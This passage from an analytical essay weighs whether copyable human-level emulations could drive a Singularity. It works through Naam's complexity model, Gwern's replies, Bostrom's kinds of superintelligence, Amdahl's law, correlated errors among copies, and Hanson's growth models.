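If p is 1, each generation is twice as intelligent as the last, so intelligence grows exponentially. If p is 2, the AI of intelligence 2 designs one of 2 × √2 = 2.83, and the next three generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83. The gains are 41%, 19%, 9% and 4%, and the sequence never passes 4, because an AI of intelligence 4 could only design one of 2 × √4 = 4. Naam gives the first two gains as 40% and 19%, and says that the AI levels off at double its original intelligence.

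In the original version of Naam's post, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the second AI is only 70% as intelligent as the first. That figure comes from dividing 2 by √2, which gives 1.41, or about 70% of 2. Dividing was a mistake, because an AI more capable than its builders can at least do what they did. Naam's updated post has the correct figure, which comes from multiplying 2 by √2 to get 2.83, or 41% more than 2. Gwern's objection, that an AI would never need to design a stupider successor when it could simply copy itself, is a good reply to the 70% figure but does not apply to the corrected one.

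For other values of p above 1, the ceiling is 2^(p/(p−1)). With p = 3 it is 2.8, and with p = 1.5 it is 8. Naam wrote in a follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. This is true in the sense that a ceiling exists, but the ceiling can still be high. With p = 1.1 it is 2,048, which means a mind about two thousand times as capable as the entire team that built its ancestor. Even the ceiling of 4 means one mind as capable as four organisations, each of which, on Naam's account, has tens of thousands of people. Gwern objects more generally that Good and Vinge said only that intelligence would end up well above ours, not that it had to grow forever.

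The model's numbers are not very credible. With p = 2, it implies that a single engineer, perhaps one ten-thousandth of the team, could build a mind 200 times as intelligent as himself. The model is useful for showing how much depends on p, which nobody has measured. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers calls the corresponding premise of his own argument the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. He says that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on this thesis, and that he has no knockdown argument for it.

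Attempts to settle the matter with complexity theory alone have failed. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, claimed that unless P = NP, there are no "extendible methods" in Chalmers's sense, meaning ways of making minds that people can easily improve to produce better ones. That would follow if each better mind had to solve ever larger cases of the hardest NP problems efficiently, but a mind can far outperform people without doing so. Another critic argued from the theory of what machines can compute at all, and Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all plausibly belong to the same computational class. If so, members of that class can differ enormously in intelligence.

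### Adding copies to the model

Naam's model has only one mind in each generation. He accepts that uploaded minds could make copies of themselves, but he leaves the copies out of the calculation, and putting them in changes the answer a great deal. If N copies of a mind work on its successor and their efforts simply add up, they can manage a task of difficulty N × I × 2ᵖ, so

I(next) = 2 × (N × I)^(1/p)

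With p = 2, the sequence stops where I² = 4 × N × I, or I = 4N, so a thousand copies (N = 1,000) raise the ceiling from 4 to 4,000. The table also includes exponential difficulty, where the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence J is 2ᴶ. Naam's follow-up treats exponential difficulty as a serious possibility.

| Difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence J | Ceiling, one mind | Ceiling, 1,000 copies | Ceiling, 1,000,000 copies |
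|---|---|---|---|
| J^1.5 | 8 | 8 million | 8 trillion |
| J² | 4 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| J³ | 2.8 | 89 | 2,800 |
| 2ᴶ | 4 | 16 | 27 |

Quadratic and exponential difficulty give the same ceiling for one mind, but with a million copies the two ceilings differ by a factor of 150,000. Naam's conclusion is therefore fairly safe if designing minds is exponentially hard, but not safe at all if the difficulty is quadratic.

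Emulations of ordinary people would start at a lower level. If the original team had 10,000 members, a million emulated engineers would equal 100 such teams, even if none of them was cleverer than the original members. With p = 2, the first mind they designed would have an intelligence of 2 × √100 = 20, compared with 2 for the original team.

All of this assumes that efforts add. That is more reasonable here than it sounds, because the chart in Naam's follow-up defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and two teams do more research than one. But they rarely do twice as much. Economists allow for duplicated and badly coordinated work by raising the number of researchers to a power λ of at most 1, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ were ½, a million copies would do the work of a thousand, and the quadratic ceiling would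 fall from 4 million to 4,000. If a hundred mediocre engineers could never have an idea that one brilliant engineer has, efforts don't add in any sense that matters, and the extended model isn't useful.

The ceiling also disappears if N grows in step with I, which could happen if better minds design cheaper computers or earn money to buy more of them. With p = 2 and N = I, the formula becomes I(next) = 2 × √(I × I) = 2I, so each generation is twice as intelligent as the last, just as if difficulty were linear. Exponential difficulty is much harder to overcome, because the number of copies would have to roughly double for each unit of intelligence gained.

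Even without a ceiling, growth would not become infinite by any particular date. The model counts generations, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that no amount of improvement per generation can make growth infinite by a fixed date if each generation takes at least some minimum time, however short. Fast emulations could shorten the thinking part of each generation, but not the months it takes to train a large AI model or the decades that a new generation of chip-making equipment might need. The same paper uses the term "labour explosion" for growth that comes from cheaper minds instead of cleverer ones, which is a good description of what emulations would provide.

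### Where emulations fit in Gwern's version

Gwern thinks that the complexity objection sounds stronger than it is because its defenders leave steps out. He reconstructs it like this:

1. Most of what an intelligent agent needs to do belongs to difficult complexity classes.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
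4. Solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So intelligent AIs as a whole will make little difference.

He grants that the argument is valid but says that each of the first five premises is questionable or false, and he spends most of his essay attacking them. For emulations, though, step 7 is the most relevant.

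Steps 3 to 6 concern how much better the best AI is than everyone else, and an emulation isn't better than everyone else. We can grant those steps completely, since one more competent chemist changes almost nothing. But step 7 doesn't follow, because it applies a conclusion about one emulation to all of them. Doubling a country's workforce has more than a negligible effect on its output, even though one extra worker adds almost nothing. A critic could repair the step by claiming that all the emulations would work on the same few problems, where more effort barely helps, but no theorem supports that claim about what they would work on.

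### Gwern's replies, applied to emulations

Gwern wrote his replies to defend the possibility of powerful AI in general. Some of them are much less useful to a mind with exactly human abilities.

He begins by arguing that a problem can be much easier in typical cases than in the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, yet programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. One planning program dealt with a benchmark problem of nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. The theory is correct about the worst cases, but these are not the cases that delivery companies face.

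A reader commenting on *Complexity no Bar to AI* complained that "typical" means little until somebody says which problems are in the average, and cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical cases are hard. The reply still works against premise 1, but it gives emulations no advantage over anybody else, because a route-finding program runs equally well for a living user. It helps the case for emulations by removing a supposed barrier. If hard problems often have shortcuts, more people looking for them will probably find more.

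The same goes for accepting approximate answers, and for what Gwern calls changing the problem. Warehouse robots can't see as well as people, so their owners put lines or barcodes on the floor. Employers could also reorganise work so that someone with no body can do it. But Gwern also suggests that machines might solve problems that people never could, because the solutions are too bizarre or take too much memory. Emulations couldn't do this, because they would have human minds and human memories.

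Constant factors also matter because they determine who finishes first, and Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude. He quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that P versus NP has no bearing on the differences between people and machines. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to brains and computers alike. Aaronson says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than our own imperfect ones, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

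This is probably the best short answer to the complexity objection, but it hardly helps the case for emulations, which would use the same rules of thumb as we do. The only constant-factor gain they would have is speed. Running at a hundred times real time, which might be possible on better hardware, would raise the largest n they could handle in a given time by between six and seven on a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps. The same speedup would matter far more in a race to finish ordinary work, which they could complete in a hundredth of the time.

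Gwern's next reply is that an agent can always use more resources, and the case for emulations depends on it. He points out that Naam holds computing power fixed, and that one can instead use the same model to work out how much more computing each doubling of intelligence takes. With p = 2, each doubling takes four times as much, so a millionfold increase gives about ten doublings. Copying emulations is this kind of brute force, and how far it goes depends on hardware. Today's largest known data centres could run no more than about 1,300 emulations between them. Physical work is another limit. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that particle physicists spend years waiting for somebody to build an accelerator, and that faster thinking doesn't speed up the building.

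Premise 4 is that small advantages earn small rewards, but Gwern has plenty of counterexamples. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a big advantage by trimming the last 1–2% of waste from its routes. These are rewards for beating a rival, though, and a thousand copies of the same lawyer can't all beat each other. Copying would still let every client hire the best lawyer, if she agreed to the scan, and that could be worth a lot even if none of the copies gets rich.

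He also points out that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, yet people have been to the moon. This is a good argument that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences, but a poor one for emulations, because the neurons had to be in the same brain. Copying minds adds separate brains, and 113 cats together have about as many neurons as a person but can't do what a person can.

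The evidence from chess is also weaker than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on whether one measures ratings or odds, and both are reasonable scales. Without an agreed scale for intelligence in general, linear progress on one scale can't establish that returns to computing are small.

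Premise 5 ignores compounding, which Gwern also illustrates with chess. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of about 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in each game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because a steady advantage adds up over several games. An emulation that is no better than a person has no such advantage in skill, though it might have one in speed or price. The number of emulations could compound, however, if their output pays for more computers to run more of them.

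### The passage on emulations

Near the end of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern says he does not think a Singularity requires AI to beat people at particular computational tasks, and he gives emulations as an example. Uploaded minds, he says, would not necessarily gain any new ability in terms of complexity classes. The complexity argument, as he reconstructs it, implies that they would therefore change nothing important, which he finds impossible to believe. He says such minds would redefine mortality, speed up neuroscience, and transform the economy, because their owners could copy them onto as much hardware as they had. He cites Hanson on what that economy might look like.

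He then compares training a champion Go player with copying AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Producing a human champion takes millions of children to choose from and at least fifteen years of training, while a second AlphaZero only requires copying a file. He ends by considering human-level minds running on smartphones, perhaps billions of them and more than there are biological people, and says it would be surprising if that produced no Singularity.

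The passage proves less than its tone suggests, but it is a counterexample to step 7. Emulations can have exactly human abilities, solve no problem in a better complexity class than we do, and still have large effects in total, so it doesn't follow that their effects must be small. Complexity theory alone therefore cannot rule out a Singularity produced by ordinary minds.

Gwern only asserts that there would be a Singularity. His phrase "It would be surprising" expresses an expectation, and he doesn't estimate how much a billion extra people would achieve. He also assumes that there would be billions of emulations, which no measured trend in hardware supports. And he uses "Singularity" loosely enough to cover any change big enough to deserve the name. Naam could accept every effect on the list and still not call the result a Singularity, since he says that digital minds would be neither a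 vertical asymptote nor an event horizon.

The science-fiction writer William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, covers some of what Gwern leaves out. He agrees with Naam that there will be no sudden takeoff, and adds that a shortage of computers would slow an AI's attempts to improve itself. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours of training and testing, and there aren't enough computers to test the ideas in parallel, one round takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

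But computing power gets cheaper. If it doubles every 18 months, the AI that first needed 10,000 machines would need 100 a decade later and one a decade after that. At the slower rate of recent supercomputers, tenfold every 6.5 years, this would take 26 years instead of 20. The world would then contain a civilisation of these minds. Hertling compares this to chess, where he guesses that very strong human players number in the hundreds or low thousands, while millions of computers can run the best program. Cheap copies would also remove the bottleneck he describes, since a thousand of them could test all 1,000 ideas in 12 hours.

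He concludes that speed, numbers and unfamiliar motives would make the future unknowable and probably out of our control, which is what Vinge meant by "singularity". Emulations would supply the speed and numbers, but their motives would be human, at least at first, so his conclusion applies to them only in part. The chess comparison is also less encouraging than he intends, because multiplying a skill matters only if there is a great deal of unmet demand for it. Millions of computers can now play better chess than anyone alive, and this mainly benefits people who like chess.

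### Do hard problems keep mathematicians in work?

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued in a 2018 Scientific American essay, *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, that demand for clever people would hold up for this sort of reason. He notes that "computer" used to be a job title, and that NASA still employed human computers in the 1960s. Machines took over their arithmetic, but the agency now has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever had human computers. Each improvement in computing brought new problems within reach, and people had to work out how to tackle them.

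He then writes that complexity theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back the boundary "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

The second half of this argument doesn't follow from the first. A problem that is hard for every computer is also hard for a brain, unless brains can do something that no computer can, and Myhrvold doesn't claim that they can. Gwern notes that Myhrvold's own examples of successful AI, chess and Go, are difficult in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians. If anything, the essay supports the case for emulations. If every advance in computing creates more work for mathematicians than it removes, people will want more mathematicians, and copying an emulated mathematician is a faster way to get one than raising a new one.

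Go is an especially awkward example for Myhrvold. Gwern notes that working out which player should win from a given position may be harder than any problem in NP. Yet programs play far better than people, and by 2018 teaming a person with a program did not improve its play. A program only has to search better than its opponent, and a human opponent faces the same explosion of possible moves.

Finding a proof is the kind of problem the objection is about. A computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If every theorem were as hard to prove as the worst case, neither people nor machines would ever prove anything long. The theorems mathematicians care about evidently have enough structure for a good prover to skip nearly all the search. Hard problems may keep mathematicians busy, but complexity theory gives no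 reason to think that only people can do the work.

The example of Go supports the case for emulations much less. The programs won by playing better than people, which is the one advantage an unimproved emulation lacks. A thousand copies of the world champion, each playing the program in turn, would probably lose nearly all their games.

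## Thought experiments: can speed and numbers replace greater intelligence?

A thousand copies of the Go champion might do better if they could think for a week about each move or discuss it among themselves first. The Singularity raises a larger version of the question of whether extra time and extra players can make up for weaker play. Good and Vinge both thought the Singularity requires a mind better than any human one. If they were right, emulations will be enough only if speed or numbers can make up for the lack of such a mind.

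### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity", and thought the strong kind would be profoundly different. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it wouldn't, since a dog wouldn't discover geometry even with that much time.

The relevant difference between people and dogs is that people already do science. They can write down a result, check it, and build on it. In the year 900, European scholars still did arithmetic in Roman numerals. About a thousand years later, Einstein developed general relativity, and as far as anyone knows, human brains did not improve in between.

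However, that history took millions of people, and each generation could drop its teachers' mistakes. One mind running for a thousand years might get stuck. Vinge expected a mind running a million times faster than its keepers to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the mind. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that an emulation would inherit some of its original's memory limits, so it might forget the first shelf of a library before reaching the last. Restarting an emulation from a saved state would cure its exhaustion but erase whatever it had learned since that state was saved.

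Vinge gave speed more credit than his thought experiment about a sped-up dog mind suggests. He attributed the human advantage over animals partly to speed, because people can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can test them in the world. He also thought that a large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. He therefore allowed that ordinary minds might add up to a greater one, but thought they would have to be joined far more closely than people are now.

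Part of the dog argument does apply to people. Some problems may be as far beyond us as geometry is beyond dogs, and thinking faster would not bring a human any closer to solving them.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

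Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence is an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The speeds that look possible for emulations are about five times real time, or perhaps a hundred times on future hardware. The same thesis would take about a year at five times real time and about three weeks at a hundred times. Only the higher speed comes near Bostrom's definition.

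To illustrate the collective form, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If someone like Newton or Einstein is born once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. On the same assumption, the chance that our own world has at least one now is only slightly better than even. With emulation, if an Einstein agreed to a scan, his employers could run 700,000 copies of him, whereas MegaEarth's 700,000 would all be different people.

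Some readers doubt that even MegaEarth would achieve as much as its numbers suggest. In *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one commenter said that the world may now have a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, and better trained ones, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

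Bostrom uses animals and unusual people as evidence that the quality of intelligence is separate from speed and numbers. Elephants and whales probably have more computing power than we do, and ants are highly organised, but none of them can do physics. People with congenital amusia can't hum a tune, although the rest of their minds work normally. Running such a person faster, or making a thousand copies, would presumably not produce a singer. If some talents depend on special brain circuits, there may be other talents that no human has the circuits for.

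Bostrom argues that speed, numbers and quality of intelligence can all achieve the same things indirectly, because any of them could eventually build the others. They differ in what they can do directly. Speed is best for long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers are best for work that divides into parts. Higher-quality intelligence might solve problems that no crowd of ordinary people could. He expects these to be problems with many interlocking parts and no way to check one step at a time. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hacks could have written the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, the work of one genius.

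People are universal in the sense that anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation by hand, including one that simulates a better mind. Bostrom accepts this but says, rightly, that it makes no practical difference. Emulating one second of thought takes about 10¹⁹ operations, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 300 billion years.

Bostrom admits that nobody can say exactly which problems only a better mind could solve. Even if such problems exist, emulations would fall short only if reaching the Singularity required solving one, and the only obvious candidate is designing a better mind.

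### Four years to infinity

If speed were enough, the change could in theory be very abrupt. If human-level designers ran on the computers they designed, and each doubling of speed took two years of their own thinking, a doubling at v times human speed would take 2/v years of clock time. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months and so on, so the designers would reach infinite speed in four years. Chalmers traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

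The argument depends on three assumptions: the work is all thinking, with no waiting for factories or experiments; the hundredth doubling takes no more thought than the first; and a computer twice as fast runs the designers twice as fast. The last assumption would fail for emulations even if the other two held, because communication between chips limits how fast emulations can run.

If the limit is five times real time, the designers reach it after three and a half years, and each later doubling takes about five months. If the limit is a hundred times real time, they reach it just before the end of the fourth year, and each later doubling takes about a week. In both cases the doubling times stop shrinking, so their sum never converges. Computing power would grow exponentially and very quickly, but it would be finite at every date.

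The better computers could still run more designers. Chalmers mentions that Solomonoff also considered a population explosion of artificial researchers. If doubling the number of researchers always halved the time they needed, the sum would again come to four years, even if no researcher became faster.

### Work that cannot be divided

Doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time a project takes. Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program, also applies to teams of copies. If 5% of a task can't be divided, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy. The table shows the speedup when the rest of the task divides perfectly among the copies.

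| Copies | 0.1% indivisible | 5% indivisible | 50% indivisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 times faster | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 20.0 | 2.0 |

At 5%, the first thousand copies provide nearly all the gain, and the other 999,000 have almost nothing to add.

If some design work cannot be divided among copies, a growing population of designers no longer produces infinite computing power in a finite time. Suppose one designer working at human speed takes two years to double computing power, and the number of designers doubles with each doubling of that power. If 5% of the work is indivisible, a doubling can never take less than five weeks. Ten doublings take 4.8 years and twenty take 5.8, so computing power still grows a millionfold in under six years. If half the work is indivisible, twenty doublings take 22 years. Nobody knows what share of research is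 indivisible, and the outcome depends on that share far more than on the number of copies.

Running the copies faster speeds up the part of the work that adding more copies can't. At five times real time, the limit of 20 becomes 100. This is one reason the notes in *Superintelligence 5* suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Someone looking up a fact online at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people looking for it are only a bit quicker than one. The fast mind also has no colleagues to keep informed. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, and they would have to explain their findings to each other in words, since early emulations couldn't exchange memories.

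Amdahl's law applies to a fixed task, though, and a thousand mathematicians don't all have to work on one theorem. The law limits how soon any one task can be finished, but not how many can be done at once. It is therefore a serious problem for an intelligence explosion, in which each machine has to exist before it can design the next, but a much smaller one for an economy, where most jobs can be done without waiting for others to finish.

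In a reply to his critics, Chalmers suggests that speed and numbers together might come very close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks this being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice.

Such a being would need to run about 160 million times faster than the original team. Even if they never had to wait for uranium, emulations of the same physicists would need 18 days for the five years of thinking at a hundred times real time, and a year at five times real time. Finishing that soon would change the course of a war, but the advantage is far smaller than the gap between people and dogs.

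The example also shows how hard it is to separate speed from intelligence, as Chalmers concedes. By construction, the being in his example does only what a few hundred people could have done in five years, but to an outsider it would look like a vastly greater mind. Vinge's dog, by contrast, could not have done the same work in any number of years.

### A thousand copies of the same opinion

Copies have a further weakness when they pool their judgement, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N copies of the chemist each estimate the yield of a reaction that nobody has run. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. The average of all N estimates contains N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r·s², all divided by N², so its variance is

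s² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

If r is zero, the variance approaches zero as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below r·s², so even an unlimited number of copies would do no better than 1/r independent chemists.

Language models are the only things that anyone can copy exactly and question like this today. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models, in teams of up to thirty copies, to questions about quantities that one can only estimate. In the typical model, the errors of two copies correlated at 0.906 across the questions. At that correlation, thirty copies would be worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, compared with 74–79% if the copies had shared no bias on each question.

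Each model had its own error on each question, and all its copies started with that error before seeing each other's answers. Letting the copies see those answers and revise their own reduced the spread within a team by 93%, but the shared error stayed the same.

Copies of a human mind might be less alike than this, but nobody can measure it yet. The closest evidence comes from asking one person the same question twice. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite psychologists who found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's guesses. Different people's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, compared with 0.77 for three leading language models from different companies. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging the guesses of any number of people is no more accurate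 than averaging those of five independent people.

The discussion so far concerns answers that nobody can check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, so someone who could recognise a correct answer would have done better with the whole group than with any single model. Copies working on proofs or computer programs would be in that position, since a wrong attempt does little harm if a test catches it, but copies advising on a war or a merger would not. Even with checking, copies would gain less from working as a group than the 15 models would, because identical minds try fewer different things.

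### Different training, better people, separate jobs

One remedy, which Bostrom suggests, is to train each copy of a scanned person in a different field. He thinks scanning a single brain might be enough to capture most of the economic gains. The training would still take time. Ten subjective years of medical school and hospital work would take two years at five times real time, or five weeks at a hundred times.

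Different training would give the copies different knowledge, but probably not different temperaments. If the original were overconfident, the employer would get an overconfident surgeon and an overconfident accountant. A change of viewpoint may help. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research that found people's second guesses are more useful if they start from a different premise. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič tried something similar with language models, giving each copy a different prompt, the improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

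A more promising reply is to copy only the best people. If errors correlate at 0.9, averaging the answers of even an unlimited number of copies reduces the variance of the error by just 10%. Choosing someone whose typical error is 10% smaller reduces it by 19%, even without copying. Fortuna and Bertalanič found similar evidence in language models. They tested 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team made up only of the best model.

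But excellent people may be excellent in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a team of the strongest models fails because nearly all of them make the same error. It is unclear whether top chemists resemble each other this much, though many of them had the same teachers.

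It might not take many scans to fix this. Suppose that copies of one person correlate at 0.9 and different people at 0.2, and that a very large workforce consists of equal numbers of copies of twelve people. The variance of their average judgement is then

s² × (0.9/12 + 0.2 × 11/12) = 0.26 × s².

That makes them worth 3.9 independent people, compared with 1.1 for copies of one person and 5 for an unlimited number of different people. The 0.9 comes from language models, so the exact figures mean little, but a dozen well-chosen people would provide most of the variety of a whole population.

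Specialisation avoids the problem in a different way, because people who do separate jobs don't need to average their opinions. If one copy of the lawyer drafts a lease and another drafts a will, it hardly matters that they think alike, and it may even help. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", whose members all want the same thing, to avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations. But if copies drafted all the country's leases, any mistake the lawyer habitually makes would turn up in every one.

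### Emulations that experiment on themselves

Perhaps these limits wouldn't matter for long, because emulations would soon find ways to improve themselves. Chalmers doesn't count emulation itself as an extendible method, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation of the chemist is just more like the chemist. He compares this to ordinary reproduction, where getting better at conceiving babies doesn't make them cleverer.

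He does see three ways emulations could lead to something cleverer. Fast emulations, or large groups of them, could do the research that produces a better AI. Researchers could modify the emulated brains. Or they could use the emulations to learn how thinking works and then build something new. In his reply to critics, he adds that this understanding could come after the first emulation, once people can easily experiment on one.

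Bostrom is optimistic about modifying emulations. Making the first one requires scanners and factories, but changing it afterwards is a software problem, which he thinks could be much easier. A biological brain has to fit through the birth canal, get enough energy and stay cool, and a brain in software escapes those constraints. But he expects the easy improvements to run out eventually, and thinks emulations or their supporters might campaign for laws against some experiments.

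The experiments would also be slow and expensive. A change that makes somebody quicker at puzzles might ruin their judgement, and it could take a year of ordinary work to notice. A copy running at five times real time would do that year's work in about ten weeks. At today's rental price of about $40,000 an hour, testing one change on one copy would cost $70 million. If the price fell to $200 an hour, the test would cost $350,000, and a company could try a thousand changes at once for $350 million, the price of a large clinical trial.

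This reply is consistent with the premise that emulations gain no new capability if the premise is about complexity classes, because a brain model with extra neurons still runs on an ordinary computer. But if the premise is that emulations are no cleverer than people, a successful edit would make it false. Bostrom himself says that a more fundamental redesign "takes us off the emulation path and into AI territory". Vinge made the same exception in his thought experiment about a sped-up dog, which he thought might surprise us if someone cleverly rewired it first.

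Chalmers's first route, in which emulations do the research, is compatible with both versions. Emulated engineers no cleverer than living ones could still invent a cleverer mind, just as living engineers might. If they succeeded, the new mind would make the result a Singularity in Good's and Vinge's sense, while the copies would have supplied the labour to build it.

How much work emulations could do before rivals caught up depends mainly on their speed. Bostrom imagines a project that is six months ahead of its rivals and uses the time to work out how to build AI safely. Its emulations run at 100,000 times human speed, so they experience those six months as 50,000 years. At 100 times human speed they would have 50 years, and at five times they would have two and a half.

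## Growth models with copyable workers

Growth economists care more about how quickly a society can add workers than about how clever its best worker is. People can use output to build more machines but not more trained adults. As the number of machines grows, each new one has fewer workers to use it and adds less than the one before. A law firm that buys every lawyer a second computer does not draft twice as many contracts. If a factory could build the lawyers too, that limit would disappear, because extra output could be used to make both more machines and more lawyers. A commentator for the Niskanen Center, who credits Hanson with much of what he knows about the subject, writes that human-level AI "closes the loop" of economic growth.

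Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that for most of the last 10,000 years the supply of labour rose with output, as did capital and technology. This feedback loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Emulations would restore it, even if they were no cleverer than existing people.

### Hanson's three versions

In his 1994 essay, Hanson assumes that AI is very hard to design, that emulation works first, and that human labour is still valuable when it does. Growth then comes from loans that pay for new copies. For example, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to let an investor pay for a copy of her, and the copy repays the loan out of her fees. More copies can be made this way as long as the fees cover the debt and a tolerable life. The number of emulations grows as fast as factories can build hardware, investors can arrange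 loans and employers can find work for the new copies.

The essay gives no doubling time but makes a definite prediction about wages. The fee for a contract falls close to the lowest that any capable emulation will accept, and copies of that emulation take most of the work. Total wealth still rises, so people who own shares or land could stop working and keep getting richer, while people who have only their skills would lose out.

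Hanson announced a formal model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and set it out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He changed a textbook growth model in one way, by letting machines count as labour once they are cheap enough. Output is the level of technology multiplied by each input raised to a power. He sets the powers at 0.5 for ordinary capital, 0.25 for labour and 0.02 for ordinary computers. These add up to 0.77, a deliberately cautious assumption under which doubling every input raises output by only 71%.

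He then supposes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that technology improves by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a fall of about 34.7% a year with continuous compounding. Without machine workers, growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

With them, labour's 0.25 moves from the input that grows with the birth rate to the input that gets cheaper every year:

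(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The formula also shows how much of the jump depends on each assumption. Hanson worked out the first three cases below. The last two use his formula but assume slower progress in computing.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
| Machine workers, but some jobs stay human (a power of 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
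| Machine workers whose cost falls only as fast as links between chips have improved | 24% | just under 3 years |
| Machine workers, with computer prices constant | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row surprised me less than it may surprise readers of Hanson's popular articles, but it matters.

In this model, the tenfold jump in growth requires both workers that factories can build and a falling cost of building them. If computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy full of emulations would grow no faster than the economy did before them. Hanson's assumed price trend has held up well, since the tenfold improvement every 6.5 years between Roadrunner and El Capitan also amounts to halving the cost about every two years.

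Wages fall as fast as computer prices do, because investors keep building workers until a worker earns no more than the same hardware would earn in another use. If output grows at 45% a year while wages fall at 35%, the workforce must be growing at about 80% a year, doubling roughly every ten months. Human wages fall too, unless customers insist on being served by living people.

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum drops the equations and assumes that emulations are the cheapest smart machines. He pictures human jobs as land and machine jobs as a rising sea. Because an emulation's strengths and weaknesses match a person's, most jobs lie on a wide plateau, and a small further fall in price floods nearly all of it. Three things then speed up growth:

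- Factories can build workers faster than families and schools can raise them, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth rates by itself.
- The cost of a worker falls as fast as the cost of computing.
- A bigger economy uses and studies computers more, so they improve faster.

Robin Hanson expects wages to settle at the cost of running a machine worker. His forecast that the economy would double in weeks or months comes only from extrapolating the jumps in growth that followed farming and industry. His growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, or a little under six months if the exponent on each input is a fifth larger.

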